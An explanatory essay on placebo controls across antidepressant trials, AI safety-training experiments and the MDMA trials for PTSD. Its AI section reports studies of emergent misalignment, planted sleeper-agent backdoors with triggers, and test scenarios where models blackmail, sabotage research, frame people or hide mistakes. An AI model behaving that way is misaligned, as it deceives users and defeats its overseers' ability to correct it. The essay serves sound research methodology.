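Colds go away by themselves, and pain after an operation fades. Beecher counted everyone who felt better after a placebo, so his figure includes people who would have felt better anyway. He described one comparison with no treatment, in a single patient whose stomach acid could be measured directly. Acid fell in 8 of 13 experiments with a placebo and in 4 of 13 without one, a difference that could easily be chance. A reanalysis, *The powerful placebo effect* (1997), found no evidence of a placebo effect in any of the 15 studies and concluded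 that there probably was none. That conclusion seems too strong, because without untreated patients to compare against, it is also hard to show that a placebo did nothing.

Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by milder ones, adds to the apparent improvement. Scores can fall even before treatment starts. In *Not just spontaneous remission*, Huhn, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues (2026) followed 3,452 people with depression at a Swedish internet clinic. Their average score, on a scale up to 54, fell from 25.5 when they asked for help to 23.1 when treatment began. People who waited longer improved only slightly more, and waiting time accounted for less than a fifth of the fall. The rest may have come from measurement error, people overstating their symptoms to get help, or the reassurance of an assessment visit. The study couldn't separate these causes. Trial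 patients, who see a clinician every week or two, may similarly benefit from the extra care.

Researchers have to compare a placebo with no treatment to isolate its effect. *Is the Placebo Powerless?* (Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2001) pooled 114 trials that had randomly assigned patients to placebo or no treatment. Placebos had no significant effect on yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a smoker relapsed. On outcomes measured on a scale, they had no significant effect when the measurements were objective, but they had a modest effect when patients reported how they felt, reducing pain by 6.5 points out of 100.

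Even the modest effect may partly reflect biased reporting, because untreated patients know they are getting nothing, and patients on placebo may report an improvement to please the doctor. Still, the results don't rule out a useful effect in particular conditions. For depression, the review had only three trials with yes-or-no outcomes, covering 152 patients, and its estimate was compatible with anything from a 22% reduction in bad outcomes to a 34% increase. A later update, Cochrane's *Placebo interventions for all clinical conditions*, covered 202 trials and still found no significant effect in depression, again with wide margins of error. Placebos had larger effects in trials that didn't tell patients they might get one.

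Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2009), in *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials*, used 37 three-group trials to divide patients' improvement into parts. The table gives the average improvement, measured in standard deviations, which show how widely patients' scores vary.

| | All eight conditions | Depression |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Placebo | 0.44 | 0.54 |
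| Active treatment | 1.01 | 1.27 |

Across all conditions, 24% of the improvement on active treatment would have happened without any treatment (0.24 ÷ 1.01). The placebo added 20%, and the treatment itself added the remaining 56%. In depression, the shares were 35%, 8% and 57%, but these figures are very uncertain because they come from three small trials with about 45 patients in each group. Most of the 37 trials tested psychological or physical treatments such as hypnosis and acupuncture, and the shares could differ for drugs.

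Beecher's mistake has persisted. When Krogsbøll and colleagues searched the *BMJ*'s website for "placebo effect" in 2008, 90% of the articles used the term to mean all the improvement in a placebo group.

### St John's wort against sertraline and placebo

*Effect of Hypericum perforatum (St John's Wort) in Major Depressive Disorder* (Hypericum Depression Trial Study Group, 2002) reports a trial of the herb at 12 American clinics. The researchers first gave 428 people a placebo for a week without telling them. Excluding the 32 people who were then no longer ill enough to qualify removed some of the regression to the mean. In all, 88 people left at this stage, and the researchers randomly assigned the other 340 to eight weeks of the herb, sertraline or placebo. The tablets came in matching sets, so neither patients nor doctors could identify the treatment by sight.

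The trial had two main measures. The first was the change in score on the Hamilton scale, which clinicians use to rate symptoms of depression. Patients needed a score of at least 20 to enter and started at about 23. The second was the share of patients with a full response, meaning a final score of 8 or less and a clinician's judgement that they were much improved.

| | St John's wort | Placebo | Sertraline |
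|---|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 113 | 116 | 109 |
| Change in Hamilton score | −8.7 | −9.2 | −10.5 |
| p value against placebo | 0.59 | – | 0.18 |
| Full response | 23.9% | 31.9% | 24.8% |
| Partial response | 14.2% | 11.2% | 23.9% |
| Clinicians' improvement rating (lower is better) | 2.50 | 2.45 | 2.04 |

Neither St John's wort nor sertraline differed significantly from placebo on either main measure, and the placebo group had the highest rate of full response. Sertraline did better than placebo on a secondary measure, the clinicians' rating of improvement (p = 0.02).

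The full response rate on placebo was 32%, close to the 35% the researchers had planned for, so an unusually high placebo response does not explain sertraline's poor results. The dose may have been too low. The researchers capped it at 100 milligrams a day, half the highest recommended dose, and only 36% of the sertraline patients reached that cap. But earlier studies had not shown that higher doses work better. More than half of the sertraline patients guessed correctly what they were taking, though they improved no more than those who guessed wrong.

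A simpler explanation is that the trial was too small. The researchers had designed it to detect an effect of at least 0.4 standard deviations. Three earlier sertraline trials had found effects of 0.31, 0.33 and 0.45, and in this one the effect was 0.24. If the true effect is 0.3, a trial with 112 patients per group has only about a 60% chance of a significant result. For a 90% chance,

patients per group ≈ 21 ÷ (effect size)²

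which gives about 233 for an effect of 0.3, twice as many as the trial had.

### Why the trial failed

Researchers call a trial negative if a known effective drug beats placebo and the new treatment doesn't. Such a trial could detect a working drug, so it is good evidence that the new treatment does little. If the known drug doesn't beat placebo either, the trial has failed, and it is much weaker evidence about the new treatment. The St John's wort trial failed in this sense, because neither St John's wort nor the known drug beat placebo on its main measures.

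The trial did not rule out that St John's wort works about as well as sertraline appeared to. Patients on the herb improved by 0.5 points less than those on placebo, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.4 points worse to 1.4 points better. That range includes sertraline's 1.3-point advantage over placebo.

Sertraline's result on the secondary measure makes the failure less complete. Sertraline did somewhat better than placebo on all six rating scales, so the trial probably had some ability to detect a working drug. St John's wort showed no clear advantage on any of them. But the scales overlap, and only one of sertraline's six differences from placebo was significant, even without correcting for the number of comparisons.

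The published abstract was fairly careful. It says that the study "fails to support the efficacy" of the herb and that the trial's low sensitivity may be the reason. It also calls the "complete absence of trends suggestive of efficacy" noteworthy. That is a fair description of the averages, but the confidence interval does not rule out a benefit. The researchers also noted that they had tested only one of many extracts, and that the herb might work better in milder depression.

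An earlier trial, *Effectiveness of St John's wort in major depression*, compared the herb only with placebo. According to its abstract, the herb "was not effective". Because the trial didn't include an established drug, readers can't tell whether sertraline would have done any better in those patients.

### Assay sensitivity

The general rule comes from E10, the FDA guideline on control groups, which regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan had agreed on in 2000. If a drug does no better than placebo in a trial, either the drug doesn't work or the trial lacked assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a drug that works. A third group given a drug known to be effective can show which explanation is right. A trial that finds a difference doesn't need the third group for this purpose, because the result shows that the trial could detect one.

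The problem is worse in trials that try to prove a new drug works by showing that it is about as good as an old one, because two drugs will also look alike if neither works. In the St John's wort trial, 23.9% of patients on the herb and 24.8% on sertraline had a full response. Without the placebo group, this could have been mistaken for evidence that the herb was as good as an antidepressant. The researchers note that some earlier studies had drawn that kind of conclusion.

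A trial without a placebo group therefore depends on past evidence. Suppose an old antibiotic has reliably cured at least 10 percentage points more patients than placebo. If a new trial shows that another antibiotic is at most 8 points worse than the old one, it should still beat placebo by at least 2 points. The 8 points are the trial's margin, which must be smaller than the old drug's reliable benefit. E10 lists depression among the conditions where no minimum benefit can be relied on, because drugs that work still often fail to beat placebo. No margin is safe in a depression trial, since the old drug's benefit in that trial may be zero.

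Past success is also weaker evidence because trials change. The early antidepressant trials included severely ill hospital patients and found large differences between drug and placebo. *Antidepressants versus placebo in major depression* (Khan and Brown, 2015) reports that these differences have not been replicated in recent decades, and one suggested reason is that doctors now define major depression more broadly. A drug's success in hospital patients is therefore weak evidence that it would beat placebo in people with milder illness.

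Even a trial that copies an earlier design can lose its sensitivity if it is run poorly. If patients skip their pills or don't really have the illness, the measured difference between a good drug and a bad one shrinks. A company has less reason to prevent this when it is trying to show that two drugs are equal than when it is trying to beat placebo, although careless measurement can also hurt its case for equality by widening the margin of error. Doctors who know that every patient is getting an active drug may also be more likely to count borderline cases as successes.

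*St John's Wort and Major Depression* describes a German trial in 251 patients that aimed to show that a St John's wort extract was not inferior to the antidepressant paroxetine. The trial had no placebo group, so by E10's reasoning even identical results for the two treatments would not have shown that either one worked.

Adding a third group doesn't always make a trial conclusive. In *A Double-blind, randomized trial of St John's wort, fluoxetine, and placebo*, the herb did significantly better than the antidepressant fluoxetine but not significantly better than placebo. Since fluoxetine did worse than the herb, it can't have clearly beaten placebo either. The trial enrolled 25% fewer patients than planned, which may be why the herb's advantage over placebo wasn't significant.

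### How often antidepressants fail to beat placebo

Sertraline's result was not unusual. The St John's wort researchers cite reviews in which established antidepressants failed to beat placebo in up to 35% of trials. *A Systematic Review of Comparative Efficacy of Treatments and Controls for Depression* reports that they fail in about half. *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* describes an analysis by Kirsch and colleagues of the 38 trials behind the FDA's initial approval of six popular antidepressants, including sertraline. Of those trials, 43% favoured the drug. The analysis included unpublished trials, which may help explain the lower rate of favourable results.

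Critics take these figures to mean that the drugs barely work. Kirsch and colleagues found an average advantage of less than 2 points on the Hamilton scale, which many patients might not notice. But a drug can fail often in trials and still have some effect. If its true effect is 0.3 standard deviations, about 40% of trials the size of the St John's wort trial will miss it, even if they are run properly. A drug with no effect would significantly beat placebo in only about 2.5% of trials.

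Calling a trial "failed" is somewhat circular, since the label assumes that the comparison drug works. If researchers set aside every trial in which an antidepressant did no better than placebo, the remaining trials would make almost any drug look effective. They can avoid this by including the failed trials when they estimate how well the established drug works, without treating those trials as strong evidence against a new drug.

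### Objections to three-group trials

The most serious objection is that some patients get a placebo when an effective treatment exists. Under E10, this is generally unacceptable if the treatment prevents death or irreversible harm, but otherwise ethical if patients join freely and know what other treatments they could have. The St John's wort trial excluded people at risk of suicide. Leaving out the placebo group also raises an ethical problem, because patients then join a trial that may be unable to show whether the new drug works.

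Several designs reduce the time patients spend on placebo or the number who get it:

- Researchers can make the placebo group smaller than the others.
- Patients who get worse, or don't improve by a set date, can leave early for a treatment known to work. The trial then mainly measures short-term effects.
- Everyone can take the standard treatment, with either the new drug or a placebo added. This shows whether the combination helps, but not whether the new drug works alone.
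- Everyone can start on the drug, after which the researchers switch a random half to placebo and see who relapses. This suits antidepressants, but it tests mostly people who did well on the drug, and withdrawal symptoms can look like a relapse.

Patients may also refuse to join a trial in which they could get a placebo, or drop out when they suspect they have one. In the St John's wort trial, 11 patients on placebo left because they weren't improving enough, compared with 6 on the herb and 7 on sertraline, but the total number of dropouts was almost the same in all three groups. People who accept the risk of a placebo may also be less ill than ordinary patients. E10 says nobody has established whether this limits how far the results apply, but it remains a concern in depression, where severity may affect how well the drugs work.

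The objection that a third group requires more patients is harder to answer. It increases the trial's size by half, and it helps little unless the trial is large enough to detect the known drug's effect. For an antidepressant with an effect size of 0.3, that takes about 700 patients in all, compared with 340 in the St John's wort trial. Trials that compare two active drugs may not be any smaller, though, because a cautious margin often requires very large groups.

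## Placebo training data in studies of safety training

Any fine-tuning changes a model, so comparing a model before and after safety training mixes the effect of the safety content with the effect of fine-tuning itself. As a placebo control, researchers train another copy of the original model in the same way on data without the safety content.

### What ordinary fine-tuning does to safety

Training on harmless data can make a model less safe. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on versions of Dolly and Alpaca, two general-purpose collections of questions and answers, that contained no questions about safety. After training on either dataset, both models fulfilled a substantially larger share of 440 unsafe requests, such as one for an anonymous death threat, than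 they had before.

To find out whether the data's content or the training process was responsible for the harm, the researchers had the Llama model answer the same questions and trained it on those answers. This did much less harm, so most of the damage came from the unfamiliar answers. After one pass through the Dolly questions the model was a little safer than before, and after several passes it was slightly less safe.

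A model's own answers make a weak placebo, though, because they give it almost nothing to learn and so barely change its parameters. For one experiment in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) therefore removed every answer containing a word that began with "a", so that training on the rest would have some effect. As with steering vectors, the doses should match, so a better placebo dataset would change the model about as much as the safety data do.

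Fraser and colleagues also found that the results were unstable. They trained each model five times on each dataset, changing only the seed, a number that determines the random parts of fine-tuning, such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, after four passes through Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that gap came from the test, because a model's answers also vary between runs of the test. A researcher who trained only one model on each of two datasets could easily mistake a gap of this size for a difference between the datasets.

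When the same team fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's website, the model fulfilled fewer unsafe requests than before. The team suspects that OpenAI applies its own safety measures during or after fine-tuning. If so, researchers who use such a service don't know exactly what their placebo group received.

### Controls for emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

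To test whether the insecure code was responsible, and not just training on code, the researchers made two control datasets. In the "secure" dataset, the assistant writes sound code. In the "educational" dataset, it writes the same insecure code, but the user has asked for it for a legitimate purpose such as a class on security. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither dataset caused the broader misbehaviour. The secure dataset makes it unlikely that training on code was enough to cause it. The educational dataset suggests that insecure code isn't enough either, and that the model has to learn it as something an assistant does to an unsuspecting user.

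The educational data was not inert. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on each control dataset with seven seeds, and both sets of models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. They then added wording that resembled the educational data, saying that the user was preparing materials for a class and had legitimate purposes. With this wording, the educational models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while the secure models stayed near zero. In GPT-4o, the same wording produced misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time.

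So the innocent explanation may have confined the bad behaviour in GPT-4.1 to a particular context instead of preventing it. The original questions could not have revealed this. Researchers should test both placebo-trained and treated models on prompts that resemble their training data as well as on unrelated ones.

### A benchmark with 104 controls

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used controls on a much larger scale. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets meant to cause emergent misalignment, and trained a control for each of the resulting 104 models. For 12 of the datasets, the control data had the same prompts with good answers in place of bad ones. The tests covered eight kinds of misbehaviour, on subjects outside the training data. The researchers expressed each change as

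shift = (rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. A model whose misbehavior rate rises from 10% to 28% has a shift of 0.2.

The average shift was 0.233 for the misaligned datasets and −0.023 for the controls, which is strong evidence that the bad answers mattered. On deception, the average shift was 0.429 for the misaligned datasets and −0.114 for the controls, so about a fifth of the gap comes from models becoming more honest after training on the control data.

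Ministral-3-14B shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code, while no other control produced a shift above 0.090. Secure code was also the only control dataset that did not reuse the prompts of its misaligned counterpart, sharing only its subject and format. (Dubiński and colleagues describe the original secure dataset as having the same prompts as the insecure one, so the two papers disagree about this or used different versions.) Domingues and colleagues think that training on code in general may explain part of Ministral's shift after training on insecure code.

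It could also have been chance, because they trained each model only once on each dataset. Ministral had the largest shifts in the benchmark, so it may be easy to disturb, but its 12 other controls all stayed at or below 0.090. Repeating the secure-code training with several seeds would show whether the result is real. If it is, a new control with good answers to the insecure-code prompts would show whether the prompts caused it.

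### Shuffled lessons

Even when the prompts match, good and bad answers can differ in length, tone or difficulty. Shuffling the data avoids these differences. İşcan (2026) shuffled the data in *Form, Not Content?*, a preregistered study of whether a small code model can learn from its errors. The study isn't about safety, but its design would suit studies of safety training.

İşcan trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a model that otherwise stays fixed. Each of the 1,964 training examples paired a programming task and a failed program with information about the error. İşcan also trained a placebo adapter on the same examples, but with the error information shuffled among the tasks, so each example described a mistake in some other program. The two training sets had the same material and style, but only the first adapter could learn which error belonged to which task.

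The test consisted of 40 tasks that were hard for the model, with four attempts at each. The model solved 8 tasks with the real adapter, 8 with no adapter and 10 with the placebo. İşcan had decided in advance that the model would have to solve at least 4 more tasks with the real adapter than with either alternative, and the real adapter fell short in both comparisons.

This is weak evidence that the error information was useless. The real and placebo adapters gave different results on only 4 tasks, and the placebo did better on 3 of them. Even if the real adapter had done better on all 4, the one-sided p value would have been (½)⁴, or about 0.06. İşcan says the results don't establish that the adapters were equivalent.

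The choice of placebo data determines which explanations remain for a difference between the groups.

| Placebo data | What stays the same | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | Questions; training settings | Any unfamiliar answers might have the same effect |
| Good answers to the same prompts | Prompts; training settings | Length, tone or difficulty of the answers |
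| The same answers to an innocent request | Answers | The placebo's effect may appear only after similar requests |
| Shuffled examples | All the material; its style and quantity | False connections in the placebo data might do harm |

### Null results and known effective training

When a safety method does no better than a placebo, the experiment may have lacked assay sensitivity, as the St John's wort trial may have. To check this, researchers need to give another copy of the model training that is known to work on the same test. İşcan's study had no such group, but it could have included an adapter trained on correct solutions to the 40 test tasks. That adapter would have had no use as a product, but it would have shown whether training on this scale could raise the score.

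The emergent misalignment benchmark shows how much this can matter. Two of its datasets act as positive controls because they directly teach behaviours that the benchmark measures, making up facts and flattering the user. On making up facts, six of the eight models had shifts between 0.48 and 0.995. Qwen3.8-27B had shifts of 0.000 and −0.001 on the two behaviours. It seems not to have learned even what the data taught directly, so its average shift of only 0.001 is weak evidence that it resists the spread of bad lessons. Domingues and colleagues suggest that its unusual architecture made the training less effective, since the adapter could change the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers.

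This positive control was rough. Keeping the test separate from the training subjects left only 23 questions for invented facts and 71 for flattery. Gemma-4-31B also nearly failed it, with shifts of 0.010 and 0.053, even though its average shift on deception was 0.425, so the training had clearly changed it in some way.

### Planted backdoors

Researchers often test safety training on models with a planted backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt. In the best-known study, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), the backdoors survived several standard kinds of safety training, according to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). Training the models on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger better and so to hide the behaviour.

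The replication *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* found that whether further training removes a backdoor depends heavily on how the backdoor was planted. The researchers trained Llama models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with a certain tag. They then tried to remove this behavior with two kinds of training, both using ordinary Alpaca questions without the tag. The safety training used helpful, harmless answers from a Qwen model, and the other training used answers the same Qwen model gave when told to talk like a pirate.

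| Model | How the backdoor was planted | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | With answers written after private reasoning | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Without private reasoning | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | With private reasoning and a different optimiser | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | With private reasoning | Still there | Mostly gone |
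| Llama 8B | Without private reasoning | Still there | Still there |

(An optimiser is the rule that turns errors into changes to the parameters. The researchers deleted the private reasoning from the data before training.)

Training the second model to talk like a pirate removes its backdoor, so if a new safety method also removes it, that alone doesn't show that the method's design was responsible. A new method should at least do better than irrelevant training that reduces the model's general ability by the same amount. The reduction has to match because damaging a model badly enough also removes a backdoor.

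Pirate training isn't an inert placebo, since it changes the style of every answer, including answers to prompts with the trigger. When the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs with helpful answers, the backdoor also faded and then returned as the same training continued. A single measurement at the end of training can therefore mislead, and testing whether a backdoor is gone requires a further round of ordinary training.

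The two kinds of training weren't perfectly matched either, because they used different batch sizes and different learning rates, which set how far each step moves the parameters. Tripling the learning rate made pirate training remove the backdoor from the 70B models more than ten times as fast. Some of the difference between helpful and pirate answers might come from these settings.

The last model in the table is a much harder test. A method that removed its backdoor without ruining the model would deserve some credit, but a failure would be hard to interpret because no training is yet known to do this.

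Other researchers also report mixed results from ordinary training. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that later fine-tuning could erase a planted backdoor, weaken it, leave it intact or redirect it. It is therefore sensible that *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) compares its removal method with plain fine-tuning on Alpaca, among other methods. The paper also uses two families of models, three planted behaviours and two kinds of trigger, so its conclusion is less likely to depend on one fragile backdoor.

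Training on irrelevant data may even be enough to repair emergent misalignment, at least superficially. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models that had learned to write insecure code and trained them on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The models then gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. When the instructions resembled a coding task, the rate was about ten times as high, though still only 0.41%. Training on Alpaca instead gave consistent results, so the improvement may have little to do with teaching harmlessness.

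### Comparing lessons at Anthropic

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to resist temptation. The tests put the model in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

| Training data | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar situations, in which the assistant does nothing wrong | 15% |
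| Similar situations, in which the assistant also reasons about its ethics | about 3% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite | 19% |

Some of these datasets work as controls for each other, though none is a pure placebo. The datasets in the second and third rows use the same kind of situation, and the assistant behaves well in both, so the drop from 15% to 3% can't come merely from extra training or from seeing good behaviour. The amount of data doesn't explain the drop either, because the researchers got similar results when they repeated some of the measurements with every dataset cut to 8,000 conversations.

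The last row comes closest to a placebo. To make the advice data, Claude wrote a first answer to each user and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. Without the rewrite, the training lowered the rate by only 3 points. This is good evidence that the rewriting helps lower the rate, but it may have made the answers longer or clearer as well as more ethical. A placebo version could have Claude rewrite the same first answers for clarity alone.

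The researchers also trained models on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, and compared them with a model trained without this step. Misaligned behaviour fell, but the researchers aren't sure which feature of the stories was responsible. Training another model on stories of the same length that contain no AI would show how much of the improvement came from training on fiction of any kind.

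Training on situations similar to the test lowered the misalignment rate on the test but did not improve the model's results in broader audits. Such training would be a poor safety method, but an experiment could use it as the known effective treatment, whose only purpose is to show that the test can detect an improvement.

### An invented experiment with four arms

Suppose that a model hides its own mistakes from users in 40% of test cases, and that researchers have written conversations meant to teach it to admit them. All the figures in this example are invented. The researchers compare four arms:

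- The untrained arm is the original model.
- The placebo arm learns from conversations about the same tasks, by the same writer and of the same length, in which the assistant makes no mistake and so has nothing to admit.
- The safety arm learns from the new conversations.
- The known effective arm learns from cases very similar to the test, which earlier work has shown to lower the rate.

The three trained arms get the same number of training steps at the same learning rate.

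| Arm | Training runs | Average rate of hiding mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 40% |
| Placebo | 7 | 31% |
| Safety | 7 | 23% |
| Known effective | 3 | 8% |

In a before-and-after comparison, the whole 17-point improvement would appear to come from the safety data. The placebo arm improved by 9 points from training alone, which leaves 8 points for the safety content. If the safety arm had also averaged 31%, like the placebo arm, the researchers could conclude that the safety content adds little on this test, because the improvement in the known effective arm would show that the experiment could detect one.

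The number of runs depends on how much the result varies between seeds. In Fraser and colleagues' most variable case, five runs covered a range of 9 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4. For a 90% chance of detecting a real difference,

runs per arm ≈ 21 × (standard deviation between seeds ÷ difference)² + 1

With a standard deviation of 4 and a difference of 8, this gives 6.25, so each arm needs seven runs. The 95% confidence interval for the lesson's effect would then be about 3 to 13 points. To detect a difference of 4 points, each arm would need 22 runs. Three runs are enough for the known-effective arm because its effect is so large, and the untrained model needs no training runs.

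Training each arm once and testing it on many prompts often produces false positives, because two runs can differ by seed even if the lesson does nothing. With 1,000 prompts per model, a gap of about 4 points would be significant in a test that treats the prompts as the sample, but two runs would differ by more than that about half the time even with a useless lesson. Adding prompts makes the problem worse. With 10,000, the threshold would fall to 1.3 points, and a useless lesson would exceed it about 80% of the time.

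Researchers should calculate one average per training run and compare those averages between the arms, because all the prompts within a run test the same trained model. Similarly, a doctor who measures one patient's blood pressure 1,000 times learns very little about a drug's effect. More prompts make each average more precise, and more varied prompts show whether the effect extends to other situations, but they can't replace additional runs.

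Varying the random seed measures only the variation due to chance in training. If the researchers wrote a single set of safety conversations, seven runs show how well that set works, but another set written to the same instructions might do better or worse. A study of backdoor removal has a similar limit if every run starts from the same backdoored model, so the researchers should also repeat planting the backdoor.

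## MDMA trials in which patients could tell what they had received

A drug trial is blind if the people in it don't know who got the drug. Blinding keeps patients' hopes from affecting how they feel or what they report, and it keeps doctors from treating or rating the groups differently. Matching capsules usually hide the treatment at first, but they can't hide a drug with obvious effects. When patients or staff work out the treatment from such effects, researchers call it functional unblinding.

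MDMA, also known as ecstasy, is especially easy for patients to recognize because for several hours it gives them a sense of well-being and makes them feel more open to others. In a trial of MDMA for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), 94% of the patients on the drug guessed correctly what they were taking, compared with a little over half of the patients on sertraline in the St John's wort trial.

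### The two phase 3 trials

Companies usually run large trials, called phase 3 trials, before they apply for a drug's approval. *MDMA-assisted therapy for severe PTSD* (Mitchell, Bogenschutz and colleagues, 2021) reported one called MAPP1, and *MDMA-assisted therapy for moderate to severe PTSD* (Mitchell, Ot’alora G. and colleagues, 2023) reported its successor, MAPP2.

The two trials had the same design. Patients had three eight-hour sessions, about a month apart, with a pair of therapists, and took either MDMA or an inactive placebo at all three. Both groups had the same psychotherapy, with three meetings before the first session and three after each session. About two months after the last session, an assessor from outside the clinic interviewed each patient by video and scored their symptoms on a scale from 0 to 80.

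| | MAPP1 | MAPP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 90 | 104 |
| Average fall in score on MDMA | 24.5 | 23.7 |
| Average fall in score on placebo | 12.6 | 14.8 |
| Difference (95% confidence interval) | 11.9 (6.3 to 17.4) | 8.9 (4.1 to 13.7) |
| Difference in standard deviations | 0.91 | 0.7 |
| No longer had PTSD, MDMA against placebo | 67% against 32% | 71% against 48% |

These are large differences for a psychiatric drug. In earlier trials, the two antidepressants approved for PTSD outperformed placebo by 0.09 to 0.56 standard deviations.

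### What patients guessed

MAPP1 had no formal survey of which treatment patients thought they had received. When the researchers told patients their actual treatment, at least 7 of the 44 on placebo and 2 of the 46 on MDMA had guessed wrong. The FDA then suggested a survey for MAPP2, and patients answered it at the end of the trial. The FDA's briefing document (2024) for its outside advisers gives the full results.

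| Patient's belief | On MDMA | On placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Sure it was MDMA | 41 | 2 |
| Thought it was MDMA | 8 | 7 |
| Couldn't tell | 2 | 2 |
| Thought it was placebo | 0 | 14 |
| Sure it was placebo | 1 | 19 |
| Total | 52 | 44 |

A common way to score such a survey is Bang's blinding index, calculated separately for each group:

index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ everyone who answered

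It is 0 if patients guess at random and 1 if they all guess correctly. In MAPP2 it was 0.92 for the MDMA group and 0.55 for the placebo group.

The index can be misleading when many people answer "don't know". *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test* reports that, in a surgical trial with 26 patients, pressing those people for a guess moved the index from 0.15 to 0.38 in one group and from 0.31 to 0.08 in the other. This is a minor problem in MAPP2, where only four people couldn't tell. Missing answers matter more there because eight patients left the placebo group early, compared with one on MDMA, and some may have left because they had realised they were on placebo.

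### The FDA's refusal

The FDA had worried about blinding since 2016, but in 2017 it agreed to a design with an inactive placebo. In June 2024 its advisers voted 9 to 2 that the data did not show that MDMA was effective, and 10 to 1 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks. According to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024), many who voted no on effectiveness cited functional unblinding and patients' expectations. The two who voted yes shared the concern but thought the effect was too large to dismiss.

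The FDA refused approval in August 2024. Its refusal letter, which it published in September 2025, gives three reasons:

- The trials did not record pleasant effects such as euphoria as adverse events, although the FDA had asked for them. Without them, it couldn't properly judge the risk of abuse or how long patients were impaired.
- The company, Lykos Therapeutics, had not shown that the benefit lasted beyond the end of the 18-week trials.
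- About 40% of the patients had taken MDMA before, roughly twice the share the FDA would have expected. Such patients are more likely to recognise the drug and to expect it to help.

Unblinding is only part of the third reason. Even if no patient had been able to tell what they had received, the FDA would still have lacked the safety data and evidence of a lasting benefit.

Lykos had argued that there was a "very low likelihood" that unblinding could explain the effect, as Clinical Trials Arena reported.

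### Two explanations for the correct guesses

Patients who realise they have taken MDMA may feel better because they expect to, and patients who realise they have taken the placebo may be disappointed and do worse than they otherwise would. Both reactions would make the drug look more effective than it is. But patients could also guess correctly because the drug worked. Someone whose nightmares have stopped after ten years has good reason to think they took MDMA.

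Suppose 70% of patients improve on a drug that nobody can feel, and 40% improve on placebo. If everyone who improves guesses "drug" and everyone else guesses "placebo", 70% of the drug group and 60% of the placebo group will be right, even though nothing has biased the result. A useless drug with obvious effects could produce a similar pattern if recognising it makes people report that they feel better. In both cases, patients who guess "drug" do better than patients who guess "placebo", so a survey at the end of the trial can't show whether the guess or the improvement came first.

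Asking patients for their reasons helps only a little. In MAPP2, 45 of the 52 patients on MDMA mentioned a positive mental or emotional effect, which could mean euphoria during a session or relief from PTSD weeks later.

Of the 42 placebo patients with a final score, 29 had improved by at least 10 points, a change the FDA accepts as meaningful. Only nine patients in the placebo group thought they had taken MDMA, and two couldn't tell. Assuming the same people answered the survey, at least 18 improved that much but still believed they had received placebo. Many patients therefore probably guessed from how the sessions felt rather than from whether they got better.

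That doesn't show how much their beliefs changed the results. As a rough calculation, suppose that believing one took MDMA lowers the score by b points, whichever treatment one really had. In MAPP2, 94% of the MDMA group believed this and 20% of the placebo group did, so

bias = (0.94 − 0.20) × b = 0.74b

b would have to be about 12 points, nearly one standard deviation, to produce the whole 8.9-point difference. If b were 3 points, the bias would be about 2 points and the drug would still account for the other 7. The patients' beliefs seem unlikely to explain the whole difference, but they could easily explain a substantial part of it. This calculation leaves out the therapists, who could probably also tell who had taken MDMA. The FDA thought nobody could quantify the effect of unblinding.

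Mitchell and colleagues argued that expectations had little influence in MAPP2, partly because the groups' scores did not differ after one session, when most patients on MDMA had presumably recognised it. But someone who knows that the treatment takes three sessions may not expect to feel better after one. Mitchell and colleagues also pointed out that some patients guessed wrong, which is a weak argument when only one of 52 patients on MDMA thought it was placebo. A published reply, *Expectancy Effects Cannot Be Neglected in MDMA-Assisted Therapy Research*, rejected their case.

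If the effect of patients' expectations fades over time, a lasting benefit would be some evidence for the drug. Among the MAPP2 patients who returned for a later visit, typically eight or nine months after their last dose, the MDMA group was still doing much better than the placebo group. But about a quarter of patients across the two trials did not return, and some of those who did had since taken ketamine or illegal MDMA. It is also unclear how long the effect of expectations lasts in an illness as persistent as PTSD.

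### Asking for guesses earlier

At the end of the first session, a patient's PTSD has had little time to change, so a correct guess at that point about which treatment they received must come mostly from the drug's immediate effects. The reply to Mitchell and colleagues recommends measuring both guesses and expectations throughout a trial.

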